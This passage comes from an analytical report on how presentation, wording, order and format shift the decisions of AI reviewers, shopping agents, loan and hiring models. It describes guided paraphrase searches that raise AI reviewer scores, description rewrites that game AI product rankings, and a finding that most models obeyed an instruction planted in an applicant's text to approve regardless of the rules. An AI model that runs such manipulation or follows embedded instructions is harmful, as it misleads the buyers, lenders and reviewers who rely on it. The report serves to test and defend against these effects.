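That figure overstates the effect of surface form. The rewriting model also received the original AI review, and some of its edits went beyond style, mostly by adding interpretations that the papers' results did not support. The experiment still shows that an offeror can gain from a general strategy without running a separate search for each document. The average gain was modest, but it required only one attempt.

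### Guided search

In guided search, the offeror uses the answers to earlier variants to choose the next one. This breaks the assumptions of the calculations above, because a refusal no longer makes the next try less promising if the offeror learns something useful from it. How much it can learn depends on what the agent reveals. A bare "reject" tells the offeror little about what to change, but with a numerical score it can see which changes help even while the agent still refuses.

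Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared guided search with plain paraphrasing on AI reviewers. For each of five machine learning and language technology conferences, the study used 128 papers that the conference had not accepted and that the AI reviewers initially gave less than half the maximum score. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4 reviewed the papers, following each conference's own reviewer instructions.

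Only the abstract changed. In each of 32 rounds, a rewriting model used the previous round's scores to produce eight paraphrases, and the AI reviewer scored each one eight times, for a total of 2,048 reviews per paper. Automatic checks discarded paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning or read unnaturally. For comparison, Kaneko generated the same number of paraphrases without using the scores.

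The table shows average scores for four of the conferences. The range in the last column covers five rewriting models, some of which Kaneko tested both with and without access to the full paper.

| Conference and maximum score | Original abstract | Plain paraphrase | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML, 5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR, 10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
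| AAAI, 8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |

Plain paraphrasing added at most half a point, while most guided searches added more than one. Kaneko concludes that feedback from the reviewer is essential. The comparison does not fully settle this, because it is unclear from the description of the baseline whether its score is the average or the best of the paraphrases. If it is the average, it is a poor guide to what an offeror could gain by trying hundreds of paraphrases blindly and keeping the best.

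Luck may also account for part of the guided gains. The search kept the highest-scoring of 256 paraphrases, and a paraphrase could score well just because its eight reviews happened to be favorable. The final scores include some of that luck unless they came from new reviews.

The transfer results are a better guide because a different model judged the winning abstracts. Averaged over the conferences, the original papers scored 2.7. Abstracts optimised for one reviewer scored between 4.2 and 4.5 with that reviewer and between 3.2 and 3.8 with other models. About a third to three fifths of the gain carried over, which suggests that much of the effect was systematic. An offeror can therefore benefit from private testing even if it tests on a different model from the one that will judge its offer.

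Three doctoral students rated how well 64 of the abstracts kept their meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. The guided paraphrases averaged between 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as plain paraphrases, so the search did not seem to succeed by changing the meaning more. But an average of 1.7 could mean that the meaning partly changed in up to 30 percent of abstracts, so a strict checker would have rejected some of them as variants.

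Li and colleagues found that a much shorter search can work on newer models. They used Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini to review 80 rejected conference papers, and most of their searches tried only 20 new abstracts. They ran separate searches that reworded the abstract, wrote a new one from a summary of the paper, or exaggerated its claims. When they took the best result for each paper, scores rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38 percent of papers. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT.

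The 38 percent overestimates the effect of surface form alone. Exaggeration changes the content, and writing a new abstract, which can also change it, worked better than rewording. Taking the best of three results also makes a chance success more likely, and up to 14 percent of papers could have passed the significance test even if none of the searches had any effect. The search that wrote new abstracts was weaker on 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*. It succeeded for 20 percent of them with Gemini and 5 percent with GPT, and the GPT rate is no higher than the test would produce by chance.

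A larger budget can help when a short search fails. Li and colleagues used about 17 times the budget on one paper for which Gemini had found no significantly better abstract, and gained roughly another point. We can't tell from one paper how often this would work. As in Kaneko's study, the new abstracts also raised scores from other models, though less often than from the model used in the search.

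Their results also suggest that wording can matter even when a case is not close. The combined searches succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI had clearly rejected, but for fewer than 30 percent of borderline ones. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, since a paper with unusually harsh first reviews will tend to score higher the next time. A higher score also may not reverse the decision. But some reviews rose from 3, a rejection, to 6, a borderline acceptance, so a buyer should not assume that an agent's firmest refusals will withstand guided search.

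Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, found a similar gap between guided and unguided rewriting in commerce. They rewrote one of ten product descriptions and measured how far the product moved in rankings by five AI models. When GPT-4.1 followed a one-sentence request to improve a description's ranking, the product's position hardly changed on average. Eleven of 15 common rules of thumb, such as using an authoritative tone, did worse. Instructions that another model had refined using the rankings beat all of these, and the resulting strategy worked across products and ranking models.

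The rewritten descriptions had to remain factual, but Bagga and colleagues attribute the gains to genuine improvements in content, so their result does not measure the effect of surface form alone. The result also depends on which model does the rewriting. With the same simple request, rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved products up by more than half a place on average, while those by GPT-4o-mini moved them down by about a third of a place.

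A test with random variants can therefore underestimate what a determined offeror could achieve. If suppliers can obtain the same model, or a similar one, the tester should also run a guided search against the agent and check the winning variants for changes of meaning. The tester should then retest those variants in fresh runs, so that a lucky score during the search does not count as a success.

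## How much presentation matters when AI agents buy

To estimate how much an agent's sensitivity to presentation could cost in dollars, a buyer has to find out how large a price difference the agent will overlook because of wording or layout. Researchers have measured this for AI shopping agents, which choose products on a customer's behalf. They express the result as a price equivalent, the change in price that would shift a model's choice as much as a given change in presentation.

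### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They gave the agent a screenshot of the page and told it to pick a good product for a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

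The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version they shuffled the products and randomly changed the prices, mostly by up to about a third. They also randomly varied the ratings and the number of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Since a product's quality didn't affect where it appeared, any consistent advantage of one row over the other had to come from position.

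They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fitted a conditional logit model to the choices of each. This model gives every product on a page a utility:

U = position + labels + β × ln(price) + rating + reviews + the product's own appeal

The softmax formula turns these utilities into the agent's probability of choosing each product, with the eight products in place of tokens.

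The price equivalent follows from the fitted coefficients. Suppose a product moves from the bottom row to the top, which adds a to its utility, and the seller multiplies its price by λ. The utility changes by a + β × ln(λ) in total. Since β is negative, the two changes cancel when ln(λ) = a/|β|, so the price equivalent is

λ − 1 = exp(a/|β|) − 1

For Claude Sonnet 4, a is 1.224 and β is −1.623, which gives exp(0.754) − 1, or about 113 percent. According to the fitted model, a seller could more than double its price after moving to the top row and still make as many sales.

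| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-row coefficient, a | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Price coefficient, β | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| *Price equivalent of the top row* | *+113%* | *+91%* | *+17%* |
| *Price equivalent of an "Overall Pick" label* | *+92%* | *+65%* | *+138%* |
| *Price equivalent of a rating 0.1 higher* | *+35%* | *+67%* | *+28%* |

The labels and ratings give the agent new information, so only the position effect concerns surface form. That effect also varied by model, with GPT-4.1 favouring the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two.

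Position still mattered when the agents received the products as a plain data list, without a page or pictures. The coefficients for that test imply that coming first instead of last was worth about 118 percent of the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and 58 percent with GPT-4.1. A purchasing agent that reads bids as text could therefore also be biased by their order.

### Why the first position can be worth 113 percent or 1 percent

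The largest price equivalents depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, because only about 1 percent of the prices in the experiment were more than double the original.

A simpler test in the same study shows that the top row's advantage is sometimes smaller. When shown eight products that were identical except that one was 10 percent cheaper, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper one every time. If its fitted coefficients applied here, it would have done so only about one time in seven, because the other products' positions would often have outweighed the discount.

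Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found similarly small position effects in two of the models they tested. They displayed two product cards side by side and raised the price of one in steps until the model chose it only half the time. For identical products, coming first was worth 1.2 percent of the price with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0 percent with GPT-4o, but 14 percent with GPT-4o mini. Two smaller models barely responded to price, and still favoured the first card when it cost 80 percent more.

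The two studies used different models and different numbers of options, which may account for some of the gap between 113 percent and 1 percent. But the same model showed both a large and a small effect in the mock shop, probably because the products were easier to compare in some cases than in others. The cheapest product is the obvious choice when only prices differ, but when brand, features and ratings differ too, there may be no obvious choice, and position can determine which one the model picks.

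The fitted model uses the same price coefficient for every page, so it cannot represent changes in price sensitivity that depend on the text. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o was nearly four times as sensitive to price when neither card carried a sales claim as when one carried a strong claim.

A manufacturer comparing bids for standard valves should therefore expect a smaller position effect than one comparing bids that differ in warranties, delivery terms and service contracts. This would also give suppliers a reason to make their bids hard to compare, although neither study tested whether that works.

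### Instructions to ignore position, and model updates

In September 2025, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction not to be influenced by a product's position. In another version, they added that the user was price sensitive. The table gives the price equivalent of the top row under each instruction, calculated from their coefficients.

| | Usual instructions | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position" and price sensitive |
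|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| GPT-4.1 | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | +23% | −3% |

Most of the effect remained when the agents were simply told to ignore position. The researchers report no statistically significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Claude's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039. With standard errors of about 0.045, this was probably a real but modest improvement.

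Mentioning price sensitivity worked much better, mainly because it made the models three to six times as sensitive to price. A small price difference could then outweigh the position effect, which remained. The instruction also made the agents give less weight to ratings, so it suits standard parts better than purchases where quality varies.

The table also shows how quickly such a measurement can go out of date. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row was worth 17 percent in August and 40 percent in September, although the instructions and model name were the same. The increase in the top-row coefficient was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the same weeks.

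Google had earlier replaced a preview version of Gemini with the official release. The preview slightly favoured products in the bottom row, whereas the release clearly favoured those in the top row. Some products lost about 25 percentage points of market share although their listings had not changed. An update can therefore make both a supplier's knowledge of an agent's biases and a buyer's test results useless.

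### Rewriting the product description

Sellers seldom control their position, because the platform or the buyer arranges the options. They can influence it when an agent considers offers in order of arrival. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a study, Magentic Marketplace, in which shopping agents strongly favoured the first proposal, so speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. In most cases, though, a seller has more influence over its description than over its position.

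Allouah and colleagues tested how much a new title could affect a product's sales. They picked one product at random in each category and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a screenshot of the page and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent features. They then ran the buying agents on the same 200 shuffled pages with the old title and with the new one.

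The new titles raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a product that starts with one eighth of sales, the fitted models imply that these gains would offset price rises of about 15, 31 and 19 percent. Most products gained much less than the average. In 75 percent of the combinations of category and buying model, the change was not statistically significant. In the other 25 percent, the gains ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points.

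These edits did not strictly preserve meaning. A leather desk pad had one of the largest gains, 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. Its new title kept most of the facts, moving "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front and dropping phrases such as "laptop desk pad", but it also added the word "large". Both titles included the same dimensions, so a careful buyer would have learned little from the word, though it may have influenced the agent. The same edit gained only 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini.

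Buecheler and colleagues provide a stricter test because some of their product cards stated the same fact in different words. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, which showed no preference between "25%" and "1 in 4", or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10. But when the card for one pair of headphones said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the card for the other said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", the first wording was worth 22.3 percent of the price. It was worth 7.6 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nothing with Llama-3.3-70B.

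The two sentences state the same return rate, but one draws attention to satisfied customers and the other to dissatisfied ones. Even a buyer that regards this framing as salesmanship should test for its effect, because a supplier can use it without saying anything false.

The researchers also compared twelve truthful rewrites of one full description. Depending on the rewrite, GPT-4o would pay between 2.3 and 8.0 percent more for the product than for a competing one. If the differences between rewrites are roughly normal, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 1.7 percent of the price. On a $400,000 valve contract, this would be about $7,000, close to the $10,000 of wording noise assumed in the valve example. The estimate comes from one pair of products and one older model, and some of the range is measurement error.

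How the buyer's software presents the descriptions can also change how much a seller's words are worth. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of text. When Jev received the product cards as ordinary text, the claim that a product was a bestseller with over 10,000 customers was worth 2.0 percent for headphones and 1.6 percent for coffee machines. In an earlier run, when it received the same cards as structured data, the claim was worth 10.8 percent for headphones and more than 26 percent for coffee machines.

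All these agents chose between listed products, so the results do not show how a bargaining agent would respond to "$46 per valve" compared with "$460,000 for the lot". Buecheler and colleagues mention simulated negotiations in which sellers obtained higher prices after being told to anchor, or open with a figure that pulls later offers towards it. But an anchor is an additional figure, so that result does not show the effect of wording the same price differently.

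### How agents compare with people

People also respond to presentation, so a buyer may want to know whether an agent is more easily swayed by it than the employee it would replace. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared leading models with people in a game. The models were far more responsive to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. Weak cues had only a slight effect on people but a larger one on models, which they led to both better and worse outcomes.

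*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes the game in an earlier version of the study, which used eight older models. Each player chooses one of several baskets containing prizes worth different numbers of points. The number of each prize in a basket is hidden at first, and the player can pay to reveal these counts one at a time. In some rounds, the game first suggests a random basket and reveals its largest count for free. People chose the suggested basket 37 percent of the time, while the models chose it 62 to 99 percent of the time.

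In other rounds, the game offered a default basket that the player could accept without looking further. People ended up with it 88 percent of the time, and three of the models always did. The default was often a good choice, so the models' scores in these rounds were similar to people's or slightly higher. The scores alone would not have shown how readily the models accepted the default.

In the 2026 paper, asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably fix the problem. Some recent reasoning models came close to human sensitivity in certain configurations, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computation.

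These results are only indirect evidence about rewording, because both nudges gave the player useful information. The suggestion revealed a number, and the default basket was the one with the most prizes. An agent can also respond strongly to a nudge without the nudge having a high price equivalent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping trials and found that they were more sensitive than people to nudges, but also to prices and ratings. If an agent overreacts to nudges and prices to the same degree, the price difference needed to offset a nudge is the same as for a person.

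### A simulated market that exploits position bias

Affonso simulated what could happen if platforms and sellers both learned to exploit such biases. The simulation has six sellers, one platform and one buying agent. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on payments from sellers. Sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to manipulate their descriptions, for example by adding keywords or anchors. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error which choices earn them the most.

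Consumer surplus, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, fell by 37 percent when both the platform and the sellers learned. It fell by 27 percent when only the platform learned, and rose by about 10 percent when only the sellers did. If the two effects added up, the combined loss would have been about 17 percent. Affonso concludes that platforms and sellers can harm consumers together without any agreement between them.

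The sizes of these effects depend on assumptions about the buying agent, which is a fixed formula rather than a language model. Affonso based the agent's position bias on the mock shop, where the fitted coefficients imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose from the top row 77 percent of the time if all eight products were identical. But when the products were identical except for a 10 percent discount on one, Claude always chose the discounted one. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the harm in markets where products are easy to compare.

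Affonso chose the strength of the manipulation effect and the weights on quality and price. The formula also makes manipulation more effective in prominent positions, so it builds in some of the additional harm from combining the two strategies. The main result held across many variations of the simulation, but these did not test whether real agents behave like the formula.

The most plausible lesson for a buyer is that it matters who controls the order of the bids. In the simulation, position bias alone accounted for a loss of 29 percent, while sellers' manipulation did not harm consumers overall as long as quality had some influence on the ranking. Both results depend on the position bias taken from the mock shop, and the second also depends on the assumed effects of manipulation and on better sellers being able to afford more of it. A manufacturer that arranges the bids itself and does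 not sell the top position avoids being exploited in this way.

### What an average effect says about one offer

A price equivalent is an average over many choices, so a supplier cannot use it to tell whether a particular offer will succeed in a different form. A change in market share, like a change in accuracy, sets only a lower limit on how many decisions flipped. According to the fitted model for Claude Sonnet 4, if the agent chooses a product 10 percent of the time in the bottom row, it would choose it 27 percent of the time in the top row, other things being equal, so moving the product must change at least 17 percent of decisions.

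The desk pad's gain of 21.8 points means at least 44 of the 200 purchases changed. Even the edits with no significant gain may have changed many individual purchases. A supplier that can try several descriptions only has to find one that works.

In the experiment with randomised prices and labels, the agents also saw each page only once, so the results do not separate the effect of the page from variation between runs. They therefore do not show how much a supplier would gain from repeated attempts.

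The shopping agents also had to choose something, whereas a purchasing agent may be able to turn down every bid. Their choices show which product they preferred, but not whether they would have refused it at that price. A manufacturer therefore cannot use those choices to estimate how much more than $40 its own agent would pay for a valve.

A change of text can flip nearly every close decision while having little effect on how much the agent will pay. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product 99 percent of the time if its description included an irrelevant sentence about a printed serial number, but a 2 percent price premium cancelled this advantage. With the sentence about buyers keeping the product, it chose the product only 72 percent of the time at equal prices, yet that sentence was worth 22.3 percent of the price. A buyer that measured only how often each sentence changed the decision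 would have judged the serial number sentence to be the greater risk.

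## How much wording matters in loans, hiring and risky choices

An AI shopping agent has to buy one of the products it sees, but a lender or an employer can turn down everyone who applies. A refused applicant may rewrite the application and try again. The chance of success depends on what the applicant changes and on whether the model follows a fixed rule or weighs several considerations.

### One loan application in seven formats

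Banks usually store an applicant's details in a table, and software has to turn each row into text before a language model can read it. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) compared seven formats for this text. In JSON, part of a record might read "age: 32, sex: female, loan duration: 48 months". In prose, the same record begins "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The other five were a list, two plainer kinds of sentence, HTML and LaTeX. All seven give the same facts, so they are true variants.

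The researchers tested ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on data about past applicants from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Each dataset covered 614 to 1,451 people, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. They measured the models' accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which counts errors on both good and bad applicants.

Format affected the scores, but no format was best everywhere. On the Ghanaian data, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct did best with prose. On the German data, two models trained on financial text got the best results, using the list and a series of short sentences. More natural text did not reliably help. With a few solved examples in the prompt, scores rose by 5 to 60 percent and the average differences between formats were modest.

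These scores do not measure how many applicants would have received a different decision. Many of the models gave nearly everyone the same answer, and a format that switched a model from approving everyone to refusing everyone would change every decision. The researchers also used log-likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate the effect of format. With JSON and no solved examples, none of the models beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method, so a bank would have little reason to use them for this task.

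An applicant rarely controls the format, because the bank's software creates it. The main risk is that a software update unintentionally changes who gets a loan. For example, prose and one of the plainer sentence formats gave some of the higher scores but also widened the gaps between how the models treated men and women.

The American records included a loan number, such as LP002101, and an analysis of what influenced the models suggested that this number affected most decisions. Azime and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive. If the effect is real, an applicant could get a different decision by resubmitting the same application, because a new application normally receives a new number.

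### Grammar and tone in a loan application

Applicants control the text they write themselves. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications to find influences on decisions that the models rarely mention in their reasoning. For each suspected influence, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two versions of an application. One pair contrasted flawless English with frequent grammatical errors, and another contrasted formal with casual language.

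The table shows how many percentage points the better-written version added to the approval rate.

| Model | Flawless English instead of errors | Formal tone instead of casual |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.1 | none reported |

The researchers reported neither effect for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast or QwQ-32B. The automated search did not test every influence on every model, so grammar and tone may still affect these four.

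In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064 to pay legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B approved the application when its grammar was correct, giving the small loan and the applicant's low debt as reasons. It refused the version with grammatical errors, giving as its reason a credit score that was too low. When grammar changed this model's decision, its stated reasons included the applicant's English only about 1 percent of the time. An applicant who relied on those reasons would try to raise their credit score, when correcting the grammar might have been enough.

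The average effect again understates how many decisions changed. For Gemma 3 12B, the size of the effect and its reported significance level imply that the two versions received different decisions in about 10 percent of the 2,191 pairs. The model approved only the flawless version in about 7 percent of pairs, and only the version with errors in about 3 percent. If it refused half of the applications with errors, correcting the grammar would have reversed about one refusal in seven. The researchers ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of those applicants would have succeeded by resubmitting the same text.

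Whether poor grammar is only surface form is debatable. The two versions contain the same terms and the same facts about the applicant's income, debts and credit score, but a loan officer might take careless writing as a sign of careless budgeting. The applicants in this study were invented, so there are no repayment records to test that inference against. Errors can also reflect a second language, dyslexia or haste, and a US lender that penalises them risks unlawful discrimination by national origin.

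Loan applicants can now have software correct their grammar in seconds and then reapply, which weakens the case for treating grammar as information. Even if errors predict missed payments among people who write without help, a corrected application is little evidence of how carefully its author writes. A lender that decides on financial grounds should therefore disregard grammar, but an employer hiring an editor has good reason to count errors in a cover letter.

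The models may not have inferred anything about the applicant. Grammatical errors might just make the text harder to process, as typing errors do. The effect of tone suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since casual text can be free of errors. But some changes of tone also changed the content. In one request for a vacation loan, the formal version added that the trip would let the whole family recharge, which is a new reason to approve the loan. The grammar result is therefore better evidence about the effect of surface form than the tone result.

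Both effects seem fairly repeatable for Gemma 3 12B, since the search found each in four out of five runs. But the effects of language and tone did not consistently carry over to hiring and university admissions, so results from loan decisions would be a poor guide to hiring decisions.

### Order and wording in hiring

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, ran an early test of order in hiring. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, to choose between candidates for six jobs. In one prompt, one nurse had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while another nurse had six years of clinical decision-making and three of patient care. The prompt said both kinds of experience were equally important.

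The researchers presented the candidates to GPT-4 in all six orders and took 100 answers per order. They found a strong bias, which they treated as a nuisance and averaged out. The first candidate was always "A", so the bias could have come from the position or the letter. Either way, it is an effect of surface form, because the candidates' qualifications did not change.

Their main result was that adding a decoy, a third candidate slightly worse than one of the first two, made the models more likely to choose the candidate it resembled. The effect appeared for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, and warning the models about it did not reduce it on average. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit this by submitting a second, weaker CV under a false identity. A decoy adds an option, so it is not a variant, but it lets an applicant change the result without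 rewording the original application.

Résumé experiments by Yin and colleagues showed that order effects persisted in later models. An applicant could exploit these effects only by influencing the order, which may be possible if the software lists applications in the order they arrive.

Arcuschin and colleagues had models assess applicants one at a time, using 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. Changing names, pronouns or other signs of gender and ethnicity shifted interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points in several models. These changes are not variants, because they alter what the résumé conveys about the applicant, even if an employer should ignore that information.

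In a check more relevant to wording, they took nine changes, such as adding Spanish skills, and had a language model write each one from scratch three times. Gemma 3 12B then judged every version at temperature zero. The average effect of each change had the same sign in all three versions, and its size typically varied by less than a percentage point between them. A more professional email address, which is close to a pure change in presentation, raised the interview rate by 1.2 to 2.7 points, although its effect was not significant in the main search.

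This check shows that the average benefit of a change depends little on its exact wording, but an applicant could still get different answers from the three versions.

### The same gamble presented in different ways

Gambles are useful for testing consistency because anyone can calculate their average payoffs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles. One pair offered a 33 percent chance of winning 100, worth 33 on average, or a 34 percent chance of winning 96, worth 32.64. Another offered an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a guaranteed 3,500.

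The researchers made four kinds of change:

- They swapped the order of the two gambles.
- They turned the winnings into losses.
- They replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results.
- They asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one.

These changes produced 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times at a temperature of 1. The researchers also presented the gambles to 360 people.

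The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, gave nearly the same answers in either order. This group included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose choices closely followed which option had the higher average payoff. Order strongly influenced conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and affected them much more than it affected people.

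Of the four changes, only swapping the order produces a true variant of the offer. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, and someone who dislikes risk might reasonably choose the certain amount in both cases. The researchers' measure would count this as inconsistent, because it requires the choice to reverse when gains become losses. A list of past results also contains different information from the stated odds, since twenty plays of a gamble with a 33 percent chance of winning could easily include four wins or nine. The request for an explanation is part of the buyer's instructions, so whoever makes the offer would not normally control it.

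Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematics-trained version behaved like a reasoning model. This explanation is plausible for gambles, which are arithmetic problems. A model that calculates values of 33 and 32.64 has a clear reason to choose the first, so its decision margin can be large even when the options are close in value.

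That stability may not extend to choices that no formula can settle, such as one between a longer warranty and faster delivery. In Huang's moral dilemmas, more reasoning reduced some effects of question form but did not always remove them. So a buyer can't assume that a reasoning model will be stable when comparing complex bids.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several prominent families of models with experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. Advanced large models often gave rational answers when the task was to form a belief, but when it was to express a preference, responses became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases.

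A newer model may therefore estimate a borrower's risk of default better but be no less biased when it decides how much risk to accept. This doesn't imply that newer models are more sensitive to order, since people in the gambling study were less affected by order than conversational models were. Many human biases concern attitudes to risk, and a model can share these biases and still give the same answer to every variant of an offer.

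### Two opposite results on framing

Two studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether presentation changes important decisions. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that reframing a case without changing its facts reversed 28.6 percent of decisions. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) found that emotional stories had almost no effect on decisions governed by explicit rules.

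Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark called FRAGILE from 24,070 scenarios covering moral dilemmas, the choice of which patient to treat first, US Supreme Court cases, and conflicts between personal obligations. For each scenario, they recorded which of two options a model chose, then reframed the scenario to favour the other option. The reframed versions stressed different values, emphasised immediate or distant consequences, or described the other option more vividly. They also tested ordinary paraphrases.

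The table shows the range of flip rates for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, averaged over the four kinds of scenario.

| Type of frame | With the frame | With a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Vivid description | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Only the paraphrases are true variants here, and they flipped about 18 percent of decisions on average, so framing added only about 10 percentage points to the flip rate. Vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrases, but stressing different values roughly doubled the rate. *FRAGILE* (2026), a conference paper on the same benchmark, reports that the flips consistently went in the direction the frame was meant to push.

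Some paraphrase flips occurred even when the options were not nearly tied. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, more than three quarters of the flips moved the probability of an option by less than 15 percentage points, but in the other two models most flips involved larger changes. The researchers took a majority vote over several samples for each version, which reduces sampling randomness but may not remove it when the options are nearly tied.

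The frames also may not preserve the facts, as the researchers claim they do. In their example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The framed texts scored high on automated checks for preserving facts, but a reader could object that a contested idea need not be harmful. These frames are closer to persuasion than to a change of layout.

Chun and Elkins tested eight models on nine cases in healthcare, finance and education. In one case, an applicant wanted to refinance a mortgage but had a credit score of 672, below the required 680. One version added an emotional account of housing insecurity and danger, and another added a neutral passage of similar length about, for example, a botanical garden. Neither changed the credit score, so the correct decision was always to refuse. Varying the level of emotion and the style of writing across the nine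 cases produced 162 prompts.

The researchers measured the effect with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates with the emotional and the neutral text. The result was 0.003, a difference of at most about 0.15 percentage points. Chun and Elkins cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 from earlier studies of people, or about 15 to 39 percentage points when approval rates are near one half. Those studies used other tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

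The effect remained negligible when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore such stories. When they placed the story among the facts of the case, approvals rose by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In five additional immigration cases, the effect was 0.8 points. Yet seven of the eight models complied when the applicant's text contained a direct instruction to approve regardless of the rules.

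### What could explain the gap

The two headline figures measure different things. Cohen's h compares average approval rates, so flips in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in a change in accuracy. Some individual decisions in the rule-based cases could therefore have changed without affecting h. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a clear rule leaves less room for flips in either direction.

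The type of change also differed between the studies. Hwang and colleagues reframed the considerations that the model had to weigh, and always pushed against its first choice. Chun and Elkins added stories they had designed to be irrelevant to the rule, such as ones about a botanical garden or a housing crisis, which have no bearing on whether 672 is below 680.

Model size is a less likely explanation. The main results on framing come from small open models, but Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and commercial ones.

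The most convincing explanation is that explicit rules produce larger decision margins. To see how much this could matter in the margin model, suppose for simplicity that every case in FRAGILE has a margin of 1.28 for or against an option and that the wording noise is 1. Two random paraphrases would then receive different decisions 18 percent of the time, as in the experiment. A frame that pushes the log-odds by 0.5 against whichever option was chosen first would raise the flip rate to 29 percent. If the same frame pushed towards approval in a case with a margin of −3, it would raise the approval rate only from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

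Real cases have many different margins, so this calculation shows only that the same sensitivity could produce both results. The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues offers some support. Gemma 3 12B had to weigh a credit score of 584 against a small loan and low debts. It could justify either decision, and a change in grammar was enough to change the outcome. A fixed minimum score of 680 would have required rejection regardless of the other factors.

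These studies also differ in their models and in the changes they tested, so they cannot prove that the rule makes the difference. A direct test would give the same models the same paraphrases and frames for one set of loan applications, once with a minimum credit score and once with an instruction to use judgement. If the explanation is right, the flip rate should fall sharply when the rule is present, except for applications where the rule is unclear.

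### What a refused applicant can change

Whether an applicant can benefit from these effects depends on who controls the text in question.

| Change | Same meaning? | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | Yes | Lender or employer |
| Order of candidates | Yes | Lender or employer |
| Paraphrase | Yes | Applicant |
| Corrected grammar | Yes, unless writing skill matters | Applicant |
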